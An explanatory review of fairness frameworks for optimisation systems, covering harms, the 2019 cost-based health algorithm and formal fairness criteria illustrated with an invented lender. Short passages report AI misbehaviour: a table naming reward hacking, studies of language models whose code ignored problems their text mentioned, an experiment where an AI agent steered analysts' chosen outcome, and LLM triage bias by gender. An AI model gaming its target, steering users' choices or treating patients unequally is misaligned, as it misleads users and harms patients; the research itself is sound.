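# Fairness frameworks for optimisation systems: the harms they target, the criteria they use and what they miss

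## What are optimisation systems and fairness frameworks?

An optimisation system is deployed software that keeps adjusting its decisions to maximise or minimise some quantity, using feedback from the people and places it acts on. Ride-hailing companies use such systems to set fares, banks to decide on loans, advertising networks to choose which advert a visitor sees, and navigation apps to propose routes. The organisation behind the system chooses the quantity, known as the objective, which is usually profit or something close to it, such as clicks or minutes saved for customers. A fairness framework is a set of formal rules for limiting the harm such a system does to people, most often by comparing its results for different groups.

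These frameworks address the concern that a system can score very well on its objective and still serve particular people badly. Ferrara (2026) gives three examples in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. A credit model might maximise a bank's overall profit while turning down creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data still reflect redlining, the former American practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. An online marketplace might raise total sales by promoting popular brands over highly rated products from small minority-owned firms. A route planner might improve traffic across a city while diverting all passing trade from one district's shops.

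### Objectives, decisions and constraints

The mathematics of optimisation is much older than the software that uses it. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes how American and Soviet mathematicians and economists worked out ways to allocate limited budgets during the Second World War, for purposes ranging from wood production to air forces. An optimisation problem still has the same parts. The decision is whatever the decision maker can choose, such as a route for each truck or a yes or no for each applicant. The objective is a function that assigns a number to every possible choice. Constraints rule out some choices, such as those that would exceed the budget, and the solution is the best-scoring choice that remains.

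Each part involves judgement. Laufer and colleagues describe a delivery company whose planners assume that every truck covers a fixed distance per gallon. This assumption makes the problem easier to solve but leaves speed, traffic lights and fuel grade out of the calculation. More generally, anything missing from both the objective and the constraints does not affect which choice ranks best. If the planners minimise fuel and leave out noise, the model does not penalise a route past a hospital at three in the morning.

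Most constraints describe scarcity. But a planner can also add a constraint to rule out options that are feasible but wrong. Laufer and colleagues call these "values-driven constraints" and note that fairness is a particularly common one.

### From a score to a decision

A lender does not know in advance which applicants will repay, so it fits a statistical model to past loans and uses it to turn each applicant's file into a score. In the simplest case, the score is an estimated probability of repayment. Fitting the model is also an optimisation problem, but it minimises prediction error, whereas the lender's decision maximises profit.

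The lender turns a score into a yes or no by setting a threshold and approving applicants who score above it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) say in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the threshold is usually based on how serious the two possible mistakes are relative to each other, or on the size of the budget.

Suppose the lender gains G on a loan that is repaid, loses L on one that goes bad, and gets nothing from a refusal. An applicant who repays with probability p is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than L/(G + L). This formula for the cut-off does not include the applicant's group. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses an example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5, which gives a cut-off of one third.

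When the budget is fixed, the cut-off depends on who else applies. A housing agency with 40 flats can sort applicants by need and go down the list until the flats run out, so the fortieth person's score becomes the cut-off. Many American cities did something like this with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that caseworkers used to assess how vulnerable a homeless person was. A ranking keeps the whole order and needs no cut-off. A shop that sorts its search results by predicted sales still lists every seller, though those on later pages may feel excluded.

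Liu and colleagues stress that predicting need is also different from predicting benefit. The people most likely to become homeless again without help may not be the people who would benefit most from a flat. An agency that ranks people by risk has therefore chosen whom it wants to help, often without discussing that choice.

### A lender with two groups of applicants

An invented lender makes all this easier to follow. It scores 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and every applicant gets either 0.8 or 0.2. In group A, 50 people have the high score and 50 the low one. In group B, 20 have the high score and 80 the low one. The scores are accurate probabilities, so four in five of the people at 0.8 would repay and one in five of those at 0.2. The lender approves everyone at 0.8 and refuses everyone at 0.2. (Any cut-off between the two scores, including the one third above, gives the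 same result.)

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here repayment. In group A it is 50%, since 40 of the high scorers and 10 of the low scorers would repay. In group B it is 32%, since 16 of the high scorers and 16 of the low scorers would repay. Combining the lender's decision with whether the applicant would repay gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
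|---|---|---|
| True positive: approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| False positive: approved, would default | 10 | 4 |
| False negative: refused, would have repaid | 10 | 16 |
| True negative: refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

"Positive" means that the decision maker answered yes to the question being asked. When a court asks whether a defendant is dangerous enough to detain, a false positive is a person in jail who would have committed no crime. For the lender, who asks whether an applicant will repay, a false positive is a loan that is not repaid.

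The decision maker and the person concerned also value the four outcomes differently, so Wilms and Heitz give each outcome a separate number for each of them. In their example of a medical treatment with severe side effects, the same decision to treat helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not. In the lender's case, the false negatives are people refused a loan they would have repaid. The lender will probably never learn of them, because a refused loan leaves no repayment record.

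The lender's scores are accurate and it applies the same cut-off to everybody, yet it approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. A gap remains among applicants who would repay, of whom it approves 40 out of 50 in A and 16 out of 32 in B. People disagree about whether this is unfair, and different formal fairness criteria give different answers.

### Feedback and a changing environment

As described so far, the lender runs a single decision algorithm that takes in one person's data and returns one decision. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) argues that fairness research has mostly studied systems of this type, with the prediction of reoffending as the standard case, and that many commercial systems differ in important ways. These commercial systems take in user feedback in real time, act on the environment around them, and optimise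 over quantities that keep changing.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, express this with a small formula. Let x<sub>t</sub> be everything the system takes in at time t, θ the settings the provider can adjust, and U the provider's utility, meaning how much value it gets from the system. At each step the provider picks

θ<sub>t</sub> = the θ that maximises U(x<sub>t</sub>; θ).

Those settings affect what people do next, which changes the inputs at time t + 1, and the provider then optimises again. Uber is their main example. The company draws on what riders and drivers do in the app, on maps and tracking data from other firms, and on market conditions and regulation. It uses these to produce matches and prices, and both riders and drivers respond to them.

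The invented lender would become an optimisation system if it refitted its model every month on the latest repayments, tried different interest rates on different customers and adjusted its cut-off according to the results. The distinction is not sharp, and many real lenders presumably fall in between. It matters for fairness because a check on one month's scores and approvals covers only that month, and by the next the lender may have a different model and different applicants.

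### Provider, users and non-users

The provider is the organisation that builds or runs the system and chooses its objective. Users are the people who deal with the system and receive its decisions. In public services, "user" can also mean the judge or caseworker who consults a score, which is how Liu and colleagues use it. For questions of fairness, the person who receives the decision matters more, whether they chose to use the system, as an Uber driver does, or had no choice, like a defendant given a risk assessment.

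Non-users are people the system affects even though they have no dealings with it. The standard example comes from Leonia, a small town in New Jersey beside one of the bridges into New York City. When the highway was busy, the navigation app Waze sent drivers through the town, which filled its streets at rush hour. The drivers, who were users, got a faster route, while the residents got the traffic. Overdorf and colleagues point out that Waze has no explicit way of getting feedback from people who do not use the app. In the lender's case, the applicants are users, and a shopkeeper in a district where hardly anyone can borrow is a non-user.

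A provider can also fail its own users. Pokémon Go, a game that places virtual creatures at real locations, offered fewer of them in rural areas and majority-Black neighbourhoods because the data behind its maps was uneven. But those players do appear in the company's data, whereas Waze's data did not include Leonia's residents as people with interests of their own.

### What a fairness framework adds

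Work on fair algorithms typically goes in two steps, according to Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. Researchers define a fairness criterion, and then they look for a decision rule that satisfies it, exactly or nearly. In the language of optimisation, the provider started with the problem "choose the rule d that maximises U(d)". The framework turns this into

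maximise U(d) subject to F(d) = 0,

where F is a fairness metric, a number for how far the rule departs from the criterion. If the criterion is equal approval rates, F could be the difference between the groups' rates, which for the lender is 30 percentage points. The lender's current rule is then off the table and it has to find the most profitable rule among those that remain. It cannot do better on U than before, since the constraint removes options and adds none.

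Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out the best rules for deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule applies the same risk threshold to everyone. Under several well-known fairness criteria, the best rule sets a different threshold for each group. To use illustrative figures, a court might detain white defendants whose risk of committing a violent crime is at least 10%, but Black defendants only if their risk is at least 20%. Some readers will find the single threshold fairer and others will prefer separate ones, and there are similar disagreements throughout this field.

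The provider can also treat fairness as a second goal. It then looks for rules on the Pareto frontier, which are those where it cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Unlike a strict constraint, which fixes the required level of fairness in advance, the frontier shows how much of the first goal the provider must give up for each gain in fairness and leaves the choice open. Wilms and Heitz prove that, for a wide class of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier consists of a separate cut-off for each group. For some measures, the frontier includes rules that approve people below a cut-off and refuse those above it.

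Their proof allows the rule to depend on group membership, which the law may forbid. Leaving the group label out of the data does not necessarily prevent this dependence. Wilms and Heitz show a trained model that never received the label but still ended up with different thresholds for different groups. They explain that other features can stand in for the label when they correlate with it closely enough.

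The lender could alter its historical data before training (pre-processing), build the fairness rule into training (in-processing), or leave the model unchanged and adjust its decisions afterwards (post-processing). The Pareto frontier is the same for all three methods because it depends on the population and the goals rather than the method.

All three also rely on the provider to implement them. Kulynych and colleagues make this assumption explicit by describing an idealised "fair-by-design" provider, which tries to maximise both its own utility and its best estimate of the benefit to society. Overdorf and colleagues doubt that real companies fit this description, because some have little reason to give up profit and others lack the means. For example, Niantic, which makes Pokémon Go, tried to correct its map problem but found it hard to do.

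### How the field grew, and where its critics came from

American researchers debated how to measure unfair treatment in the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act, but that debate faded. The current debate is about fifteen years old and grew faster after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) covers 1,570 papers from computer science and law, which focus overwhelmingly on North America and Europe. The share of papers on a specific domain, such as health or hiring, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. The field now has its own conferences, and FAccT (2026), one of the most prominent, received a record 985 full papers, up from 812. This rapid growth has left the field with inconsistent terms, a problem that *Prediction-Based Decisions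 and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) pointed out early on. For example, "demographic parity" and "statistical parity" are two names for the same criterion.

The wider criticism came largely from people who study law, institutions and technology in use. Overdorf, Kulynych and their colleagues draw instead on security and privacy engineering, where engineers normally assume that the other party may not cooperate. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) brought in science and technology studies, which treats machines and the people around them as one system. They argue that fairness is a property of systems such as courts or labour markets, and that calling a piece of software fair on its own is a category error. In their example, a judge receives a risk score that comes with a guarantee about racial disparity, treats it as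 a recommendation and follows it some of the time. If she departs from it more often for one group of defendants than for another, we may learn nothing from the guarantee about who goes to jail.

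## What harms do optimisation systems cause, and by what mechanisms?

Optimisation systems cause roughly three kinds of harm: economic, moral and political. One decision can cause all three, so the division is mainly useful as a checklist.

Economic harm is the loss of income, credit or care. When a pandemic fills a hospital, staff may have to ration intensive-care beds, and some rationing plans use a severity score that estimates each patient's risk of dying. A patient whose score overstates that risk may lose a bed to another patient. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive-care patients in which three such scores consistently overestimated deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

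Moral harm covers wrongful suspicion, unequal treatment and disrespect. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance body DUO gave more than 350,000 students a risk score. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) found that students with a non-European migration background were labelled "high risk" more often than other students. This comparison does not show how many of those labelled had done nothing wrong.

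Political harm includes surveillance, concentrated power and the lack of any way to object. Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, now uses AI in some of its decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), patients, clinicians and regulators too often cannot see how these systems work, why they produced a decision or whether a person really oversaw it. A patient who does not know the reason for a refusal has little basis for an appeal.

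### Seven externalities

Overdorf and colleagues start from the systems and list seven externalities they consider common. An externality is a harm that a system's decisions cause to people or places not included in its objective.

| Externality | What happens |
|---|---|
| Disregard for non-users and environments | People and places outside the model bear costs, like the residents of Leonia |
| Disregard for certain users | "High-value" users get most of the benefit |
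| Exploration risks | The provider learns from experiments, while users and their surroundings bear the risks |
| Distributional shift | A model built on data from one setting fails in another |
| Unfair distribution of errors | The model does well on the most common cases and misclassifies minorities |
| Unintended actions, or "reward hacking" | The system reaches its target through a shortcut nobody intended |
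| Mass data collection | The pursuit of accuracy concentrates resources and power in a few data holders |

Most of these cause economic or moral harm, while mass data collection causes mainly political harm. Reducing one can increase another. For example, a provider might address distributional shift by gathering data on more kinds of people, but Kulynych and colleagues warn that this makes privacy problems worse.

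### How a system that performs well can still do harm

Average accuracy gives a small group little weight. Suppose a clinic tests two diagnostic models on 1,000 patients, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Model 1 is right for 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority, or 870 patients in total. Model 2 is right for 85% of both groups, or 850 patients. If the clinic chooses by average accuracy, it picks model 1, and four in ten minority patients get a wrong diagnosis. If each group had 500 patients, model 2 would have the higher average, with 850 correct diagnoses to model 1's 750.

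Small numbers also make such errors hard to detect. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited APACHE IVa, one of the three severity scores in the study above, on patients from 40 hospitals. The score predicted deaths in 11.0% of stays, but 8.1% of patients died. They detected no gap between Black and white patients, but their data supported only a coarse comparison. They could not test for a gap for Hispanic patients, who were concentrated in too few hospitals.

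A model can also fail because the people it scores differ from those in its training data. The Framingham score for heart disease predicted well for white people of European descent but overestimated risk in groups left out of its data. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* also discusses SCORE2, a European heart-risk score whose developers adjusted it to the average risk in each of four regions. Dutch analyses found that it did worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin, so adjusting for regional averages did not make it equally accurate for every group within a region.

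Experiments do harm in a different way. To find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, the invented lender could approve some low scorers at random. Of every ten it picks, eight will on average default and end up with a debt and a damaged credit record. The lender loses money on those loans too, but it can apply what it learns to every later applicant. Group B has 80 low scorers and group A has 50, so about 62% of the people in the experiment would come from B. (The two in ten who repay do gain a loan they would otherwise have missed, so the experiment is not purely harmful.)

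A profit objective leads directly to favouring high-value users. The lender's cut-off, L/(G + L), was one third for a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5. If a customer borrows so little that handling costs use up most of the interest, the gain relative to the size of the loan might be only 0.1, against the same loss of 0.5. The cut-off is then 0.5/0.6, or 83%, so the lender refuses this customer with a score of 0.8 while approving a bigger borrower with the same score. Overdorf and colleagues' example, Pokémon Go, seems weaker, because its map problem could arise without any preference for profitable players.

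The remaining mechanism is the use of a proxy, a quantity that the provider can measure and uses in place of the one it cares about. As in reward hacking, the system meets its target without achieving the goal, but with a proxy the provider itself chose the misleading target.

Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients but predicts their bills instead, because it has better records of those. In one group, each illness produces $2,000 of bills a year. In another group, whose members find it harder to get to a doctor, each illness produces $1,500. A patient with three illnesses in the first group and a patient with four in the second both cost $6,000 a year, so a perfect predictor of cost gives them the same score, even though the second patient is sicker. Better predictions of cost would not fix this, because the error comes from using cost to measure illness.

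### The health-care algorithm of 2019

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard real-world example, a commercial algorithm. American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

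The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders rarely get. They studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient and year, the algorithm predicted total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

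If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score would be equally ill on average. In symbols, with R for the score, H for the patient's health that year and E for an average,

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white].

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

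Obermeyer and colleagues ran the same check on spending and found almost no gap. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain this difference. The researchers suggest barriers such as transport, work and childcare, along with discrimination and lower trust in doctors, though they cannot separate these causes with their data.

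The researchers give two easily confused estimates of what correcting the disparity would do. The larger comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation uses hindsight about who was ill, and it only exchanges white patients for Black ones, so a very sick white patient just below the threshold stays out.

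The smaller estimate comes from three new models. The researchers trained them in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
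| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise to 46.5% to relabelling the target, but that figure comes from the swap, which selects patients with hindsight. The distinction matters because a hospital can retrain a model but cannot use hindsight to select next year's patients.

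Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. With the original target, Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

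Cost was an ordinary target. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that the algorithm had not broken any regulator's rule.

### Health-care risk tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since developed finer ways to find this kind of fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that detected the distorted cost target from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

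Modenesi and colleagues used synthetic records released by Obermeyer's team to convert the 2019 algorithm's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was almost exact, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed. But the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records, and too high for healthier patients.

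This split helps explain the racial gap. About 49% of Black patients' records fell in the underestimated third, compared with 33% of white patients' records. Even within that third, the score underestimated Black patients' illnesses by 0.61 more conditions than white patients'. When Modenesi and colleagues trained one model on cost and another on illness, the illness model greatly reduced the gap, though a small one remained. The cost model also overestimated women's illnesses relative to men's, by 0.73 conditions, which a check on race alone would have missed. The records are synthetic, so these figures may not hold for the original patients.

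An audit of this type needs a trustworthy measure of illness and a record of each patient's race. Race records may become harder to get. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026). Separately, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, describes how a growing number of medical specialties have stopped using race in their clinical formulas, though that change would not have fixed the 2019 algorithm, which never used race.

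Analysts now also ask language models to build risk models, and may let them choose the target. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models on a related fault. Patients who received intensive care may look low-risk in the records because the care worked. A hospital that trains a model on those records could deny similar patients the same care.

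Without guidance, none of the six models Zhang and Coston tested in August 2026 addressed this problem in health care or child welfare. Five newer models did so in 2% of health-care answers and 23% of child-welfare answers. In 40% of the newer models' health-care answers, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. The newer models nearly always wrote correct code when given a fairly simple description of the intervention and the intended use. Zhang and Coston did not test for misleading proxies, but they cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour, so a poor default could easily spread.

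A simpler concern is that language models that advise clinicians directly may treat patients unequally. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews audits of emergency triage, including one that swapped the patient's gender in otherwise matching cases. Across five commercial models, the decision changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Another audit, using patients' real outcomes, found harmful changes linked to homelessness and psychiatric history but none linked to race, language or insurance.

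Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight to detect inequity, while federal requirements are narrowing. None of these works establishes how many hospitals still select patients by predicted cost.

### Harms of distribution and harms of aim

The care-management programme offered something useful, but Black patients got less of it than their health warranted, which is a harm of distribution. In a harm of aim, the goal itself is bad, and distributing the results more evenly does not fix that. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition surveillance system that works equally well for every skin colour but still deprives the whole population of privacy. Another example, from Overdorf and colleagues, is a credit-scoring system that its provider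 adjusts so that sub-prime loans (expensive loans to riskier borrowers) reach all groups fairly.

The invented lender shows why a fairness criterion cannot detect this. Suppose its interest rates were so high that every loan left the borrower worse off. It approves 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, so it harms 70 people. It could equalise the approval rates by approving 35 people in each group, which would still harm 70, or 50 in each, which would harm 100, or nobody, which would harm nobody. A metric that compares approval rates would give all three policies a perfect score.

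Fairness criteria mostly address harms of distribution, and even then they depend on the right outcome measure. The 2019 algorithm did well when researchers compared groups by cost and badly when they compared them by illness. For harms of aim, the remedy may be to change the goal or not to build the system. Kusner and Loftus argue this in a 2020 commentary, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, saying that a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many ethical concerns about criminal justice unresolved.

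People may disagree about which kind of harm a case involves. If care management exists to help the sickest patients, cost was a poor proxy and a better target improves the distribution of care. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programme was also partly meant to save money. If a health system's main goal is savings, predicted cost may be close to the right target, and critics would have to object to the goal. That objection could apply well beyond this algorithm. On KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*, a guest named Ajayi estimated that roughly 60% of investment in health-care AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment, and only a fraction to delivering care.

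## What do the main fairness criteria require?

The group criteria compare a rate in one group with the same rate in another. They differ mainly in which people the rate covers: everyone who applied, everyone with the same true outcome, or everyone the lender approved. Individual fairness and counterfactual fairness apply to individual people instead.

In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the lender approves an applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and S is the score. P(D = 1 | A) is the probability of approval for someone in group A, and any further condition after the bar limits the comparison to people who meet it.

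### Equal approval rates

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).

The lender's approval rates for the two groups are 50% and 20%, so it misses parity by 30 percentage points. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule uses a ratio instead. Under that rule, a rate below 80% of the other group's is a warning sign, and the lender's ratio is 40%.

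The criterion guards against excluding a group from something valuable. It also doesn't use repayment records, which is an advantage if they reflect past discrimination. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could meet it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Second, when base rates differ, even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would fail it, because approving exactly the people who would repay would mean approving 50 in group A and 32 in group B.

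A lender could also deliberately choose borrowers who are likely to default, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Suppose it approved 50 low scorers in group B and none of the high scorers. Both groups' approval rates would be 50%, but 40 of the 50 borrowers in B would default. The lender could then cite those defaults as a reason to stop lending to the group.

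### Equal chances for people with the same outcome

Equalised odds compares people who would turn out the same way:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and y = 0.

Equalised odds requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that the same holds for people who would default. Equal opportunity requires this only for people who would repay. Hardt and colleagues introduced both criteria. Chouldechova calls equal false positive and false negative rates "error rate balance", which amounts to equalised odds.

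The lender fails both. It approves 40 of the 50 applicants in group A who would repay (80%) and 16 of the 32 in group B (50%). It also approves 10 of the 50 applicants in group A who would default (20%) and 4 of the 68 in group B (5.9%). Half of the applicants in group B who would repay have the low score, compared with a fifth of those in group A, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from low-scoring applicants who would default.

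The harm is that reliable people lose out because the lender cannot recognise them. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds, which perfect prediction always satisfies, shifts the burden of poor prediction to the lender, giving it a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts badly.

The gap exists before the lender chooses a cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a version of the criterion for scores, which requires the average score among people with the same outcome to be equal across groups. Among the lender's applicants who would repay, the average is 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B.

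Both criteria assume that recorded outcomes are accurate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrests. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a model could have equal error rates when measured against arrests and still reproduce the uneven patrols.

### Scores that mean the same thing

Calibration within groups requires a score to be an accurate probability in each group separately:

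P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s, for every score s.

The lender passes, because its scores are accurate in both groups. Chouldechova uses a weaker version without the final "= s", so a score of 0.8 could correspond to a 70% chance of repayment, provided it did so in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues say calibration is needed because, without it, people using the scores would have a reason to treat equal scores differently by group. For example, a score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance in group A but a 60% chance in group B. Researchers found this fault in the 2019 health-care algorithm when they compared patients by illness.

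Predictive parity applies the same idea to decisions. Approved applicants must be equally likely to repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B).

The lender also meets predictive parity, since 80% of approved applicants would repay in both groups (40 of 50 in A and 16 of 20 in B). Calibration does not guarantee this result. If the lender kept the same scores but approved everybody, 50% of borrowers would repay in A and 32% in B, so the policy would fail predictive parity. It would still meet demographic parity and equalised odds, since every applicant would get a loan.

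Calibrated scores can also exclude an entire group. Suppose the lender ignored its applicants' files and used each group's base rate as the score for all its members, 0.50 in A and 0.32 in B. These scores would be calibrated. But with the cut-off at one third, the lender would approve everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B, including the 20 people in B who scored 0.8 when the lender used their files.

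| Criterion | Rate compared | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approved, of all applicants | 50% | 20% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Approved, of those who would repay | 80% | 50% | No |
| Equalised odds | The rate above, and approved, of those who would default | 80% and 20% | 50% and 5.9% | No |
| Predictive parity | Would repay, of those approved | 80% | 80% | Yes |
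| Calibration within groups | Would repay, at scores of 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |

The same rule is therefore fair by two criteria and unfair by three, and no realistic rule meets all five when base rates differ between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision maker, while error rates tend to matter more to applicants. The lender wants to know whether its approved borrowers will repay. A reliable applicant wants to know her chance of getting a loan, which is 50% in group B and 80% in group A.

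### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For a yes-or-no decision, their condition is

|M(i) − M(j)| ≤ d(i, j), for every pair of people i and j.

Two people's chances of approval, M(i) and M(j), may differ by at most d(i, j), a number from 0 to 1 for how different they are with respect to the task. M is a probability because the rule may involve a lottery. If d is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This condition targets arbitrary distinctions, such as choosing the weaker candidates from a group to make the group look bad.

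Whether a lender passes then depends on how it sets d, the difference between two applicants. Suppose it subtracts their scores, and a high scorer and a low scorer are 0.6 apart. If the lender always approves the high scorer and always rejects the low scorer, their chances of approval differ by 1, which is more than 0.6, so it fails. It could comply by giving low scorers a 40% chance of approval in a lottery. It could also pass without changing any decisions by declaring the two kinds of applicant completely different, with d equal to 1.

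A third measure compares people by their rank within their own group. It treats the 35th-ranked applicant in A, who has a score of 0.8, as identical to the 35th in B, who has 0.2, so the lender fails again. Dwork and colleagues connect this type of adjustment with the argument for affirmative action that ordinary measures miss potential people had no chance to develop.

The measure also limits how far apart the groups' approval rates can be. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the least average change that would turn one group's mix of people into the other's. If the measure is the difference in scores, 30 in every 100 people would have to move by 0.6, so the gap can be at most 18 percentage points. If the two scores count as completely different, the limit is 30 points, which is the lender's gap.

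No formula can settle which measure of similarity is right. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) uses education and job experience in a hiring example. An employer who adopts these reasonable-looking criteria counts a candidate who spent five years caring for children as different from one who did not. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose it. They admit that finding one is among the hardest parts of their approach. Compliance is also hard to check because, according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), no method that works from a sample of people can guarantee the condition for every pair in the population.

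### Changing one person's race or sex

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have had the same chance of each decision if they had belonged to a different group. Write C for the protected attribute, such as race, c for the person's actual value, c′ for another value and X for the rest of the file. The condition is

P(D<sub>C←c</sub> = 1 | X = x, C = c) = P(D<sub>C←c′</sub> = 1 | X = x, C = c).

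The subscript C←c′ means that C is set to c′ in a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how variables affect one another. Changing C therefore also changes the variables it influences, such as income or test scores.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a person's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to that group. The calculation for a member with a taste of 5 has three steps:

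1. Infer the hidden factor from the file. Here aggressiveness is 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the person's race in the model and leave aggressiveness alone.
3. Recalculate everything that follows. The taste for red is now 3.

An insurer that bases prices on a preference for red would charge this driver less after the change, which violates the criterion. An insurer that bases prices on inferred aggressiveness would charge the same price as before.

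Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They assumed that race and sex affect admission test scores and grades, and inferred a hidden quantity, "knowledge", that race and sex do not affect. Predicting first-year grades from knowledge alone gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables, including race and sex.

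The result is only as reliable as the causal model. Nobody can observe "knowledge", and someone else might draw the causal links differently. Kusner and colleagues accept that even experiments generally cannot test all the model's assumptions, which they describe as provisional conjectures.

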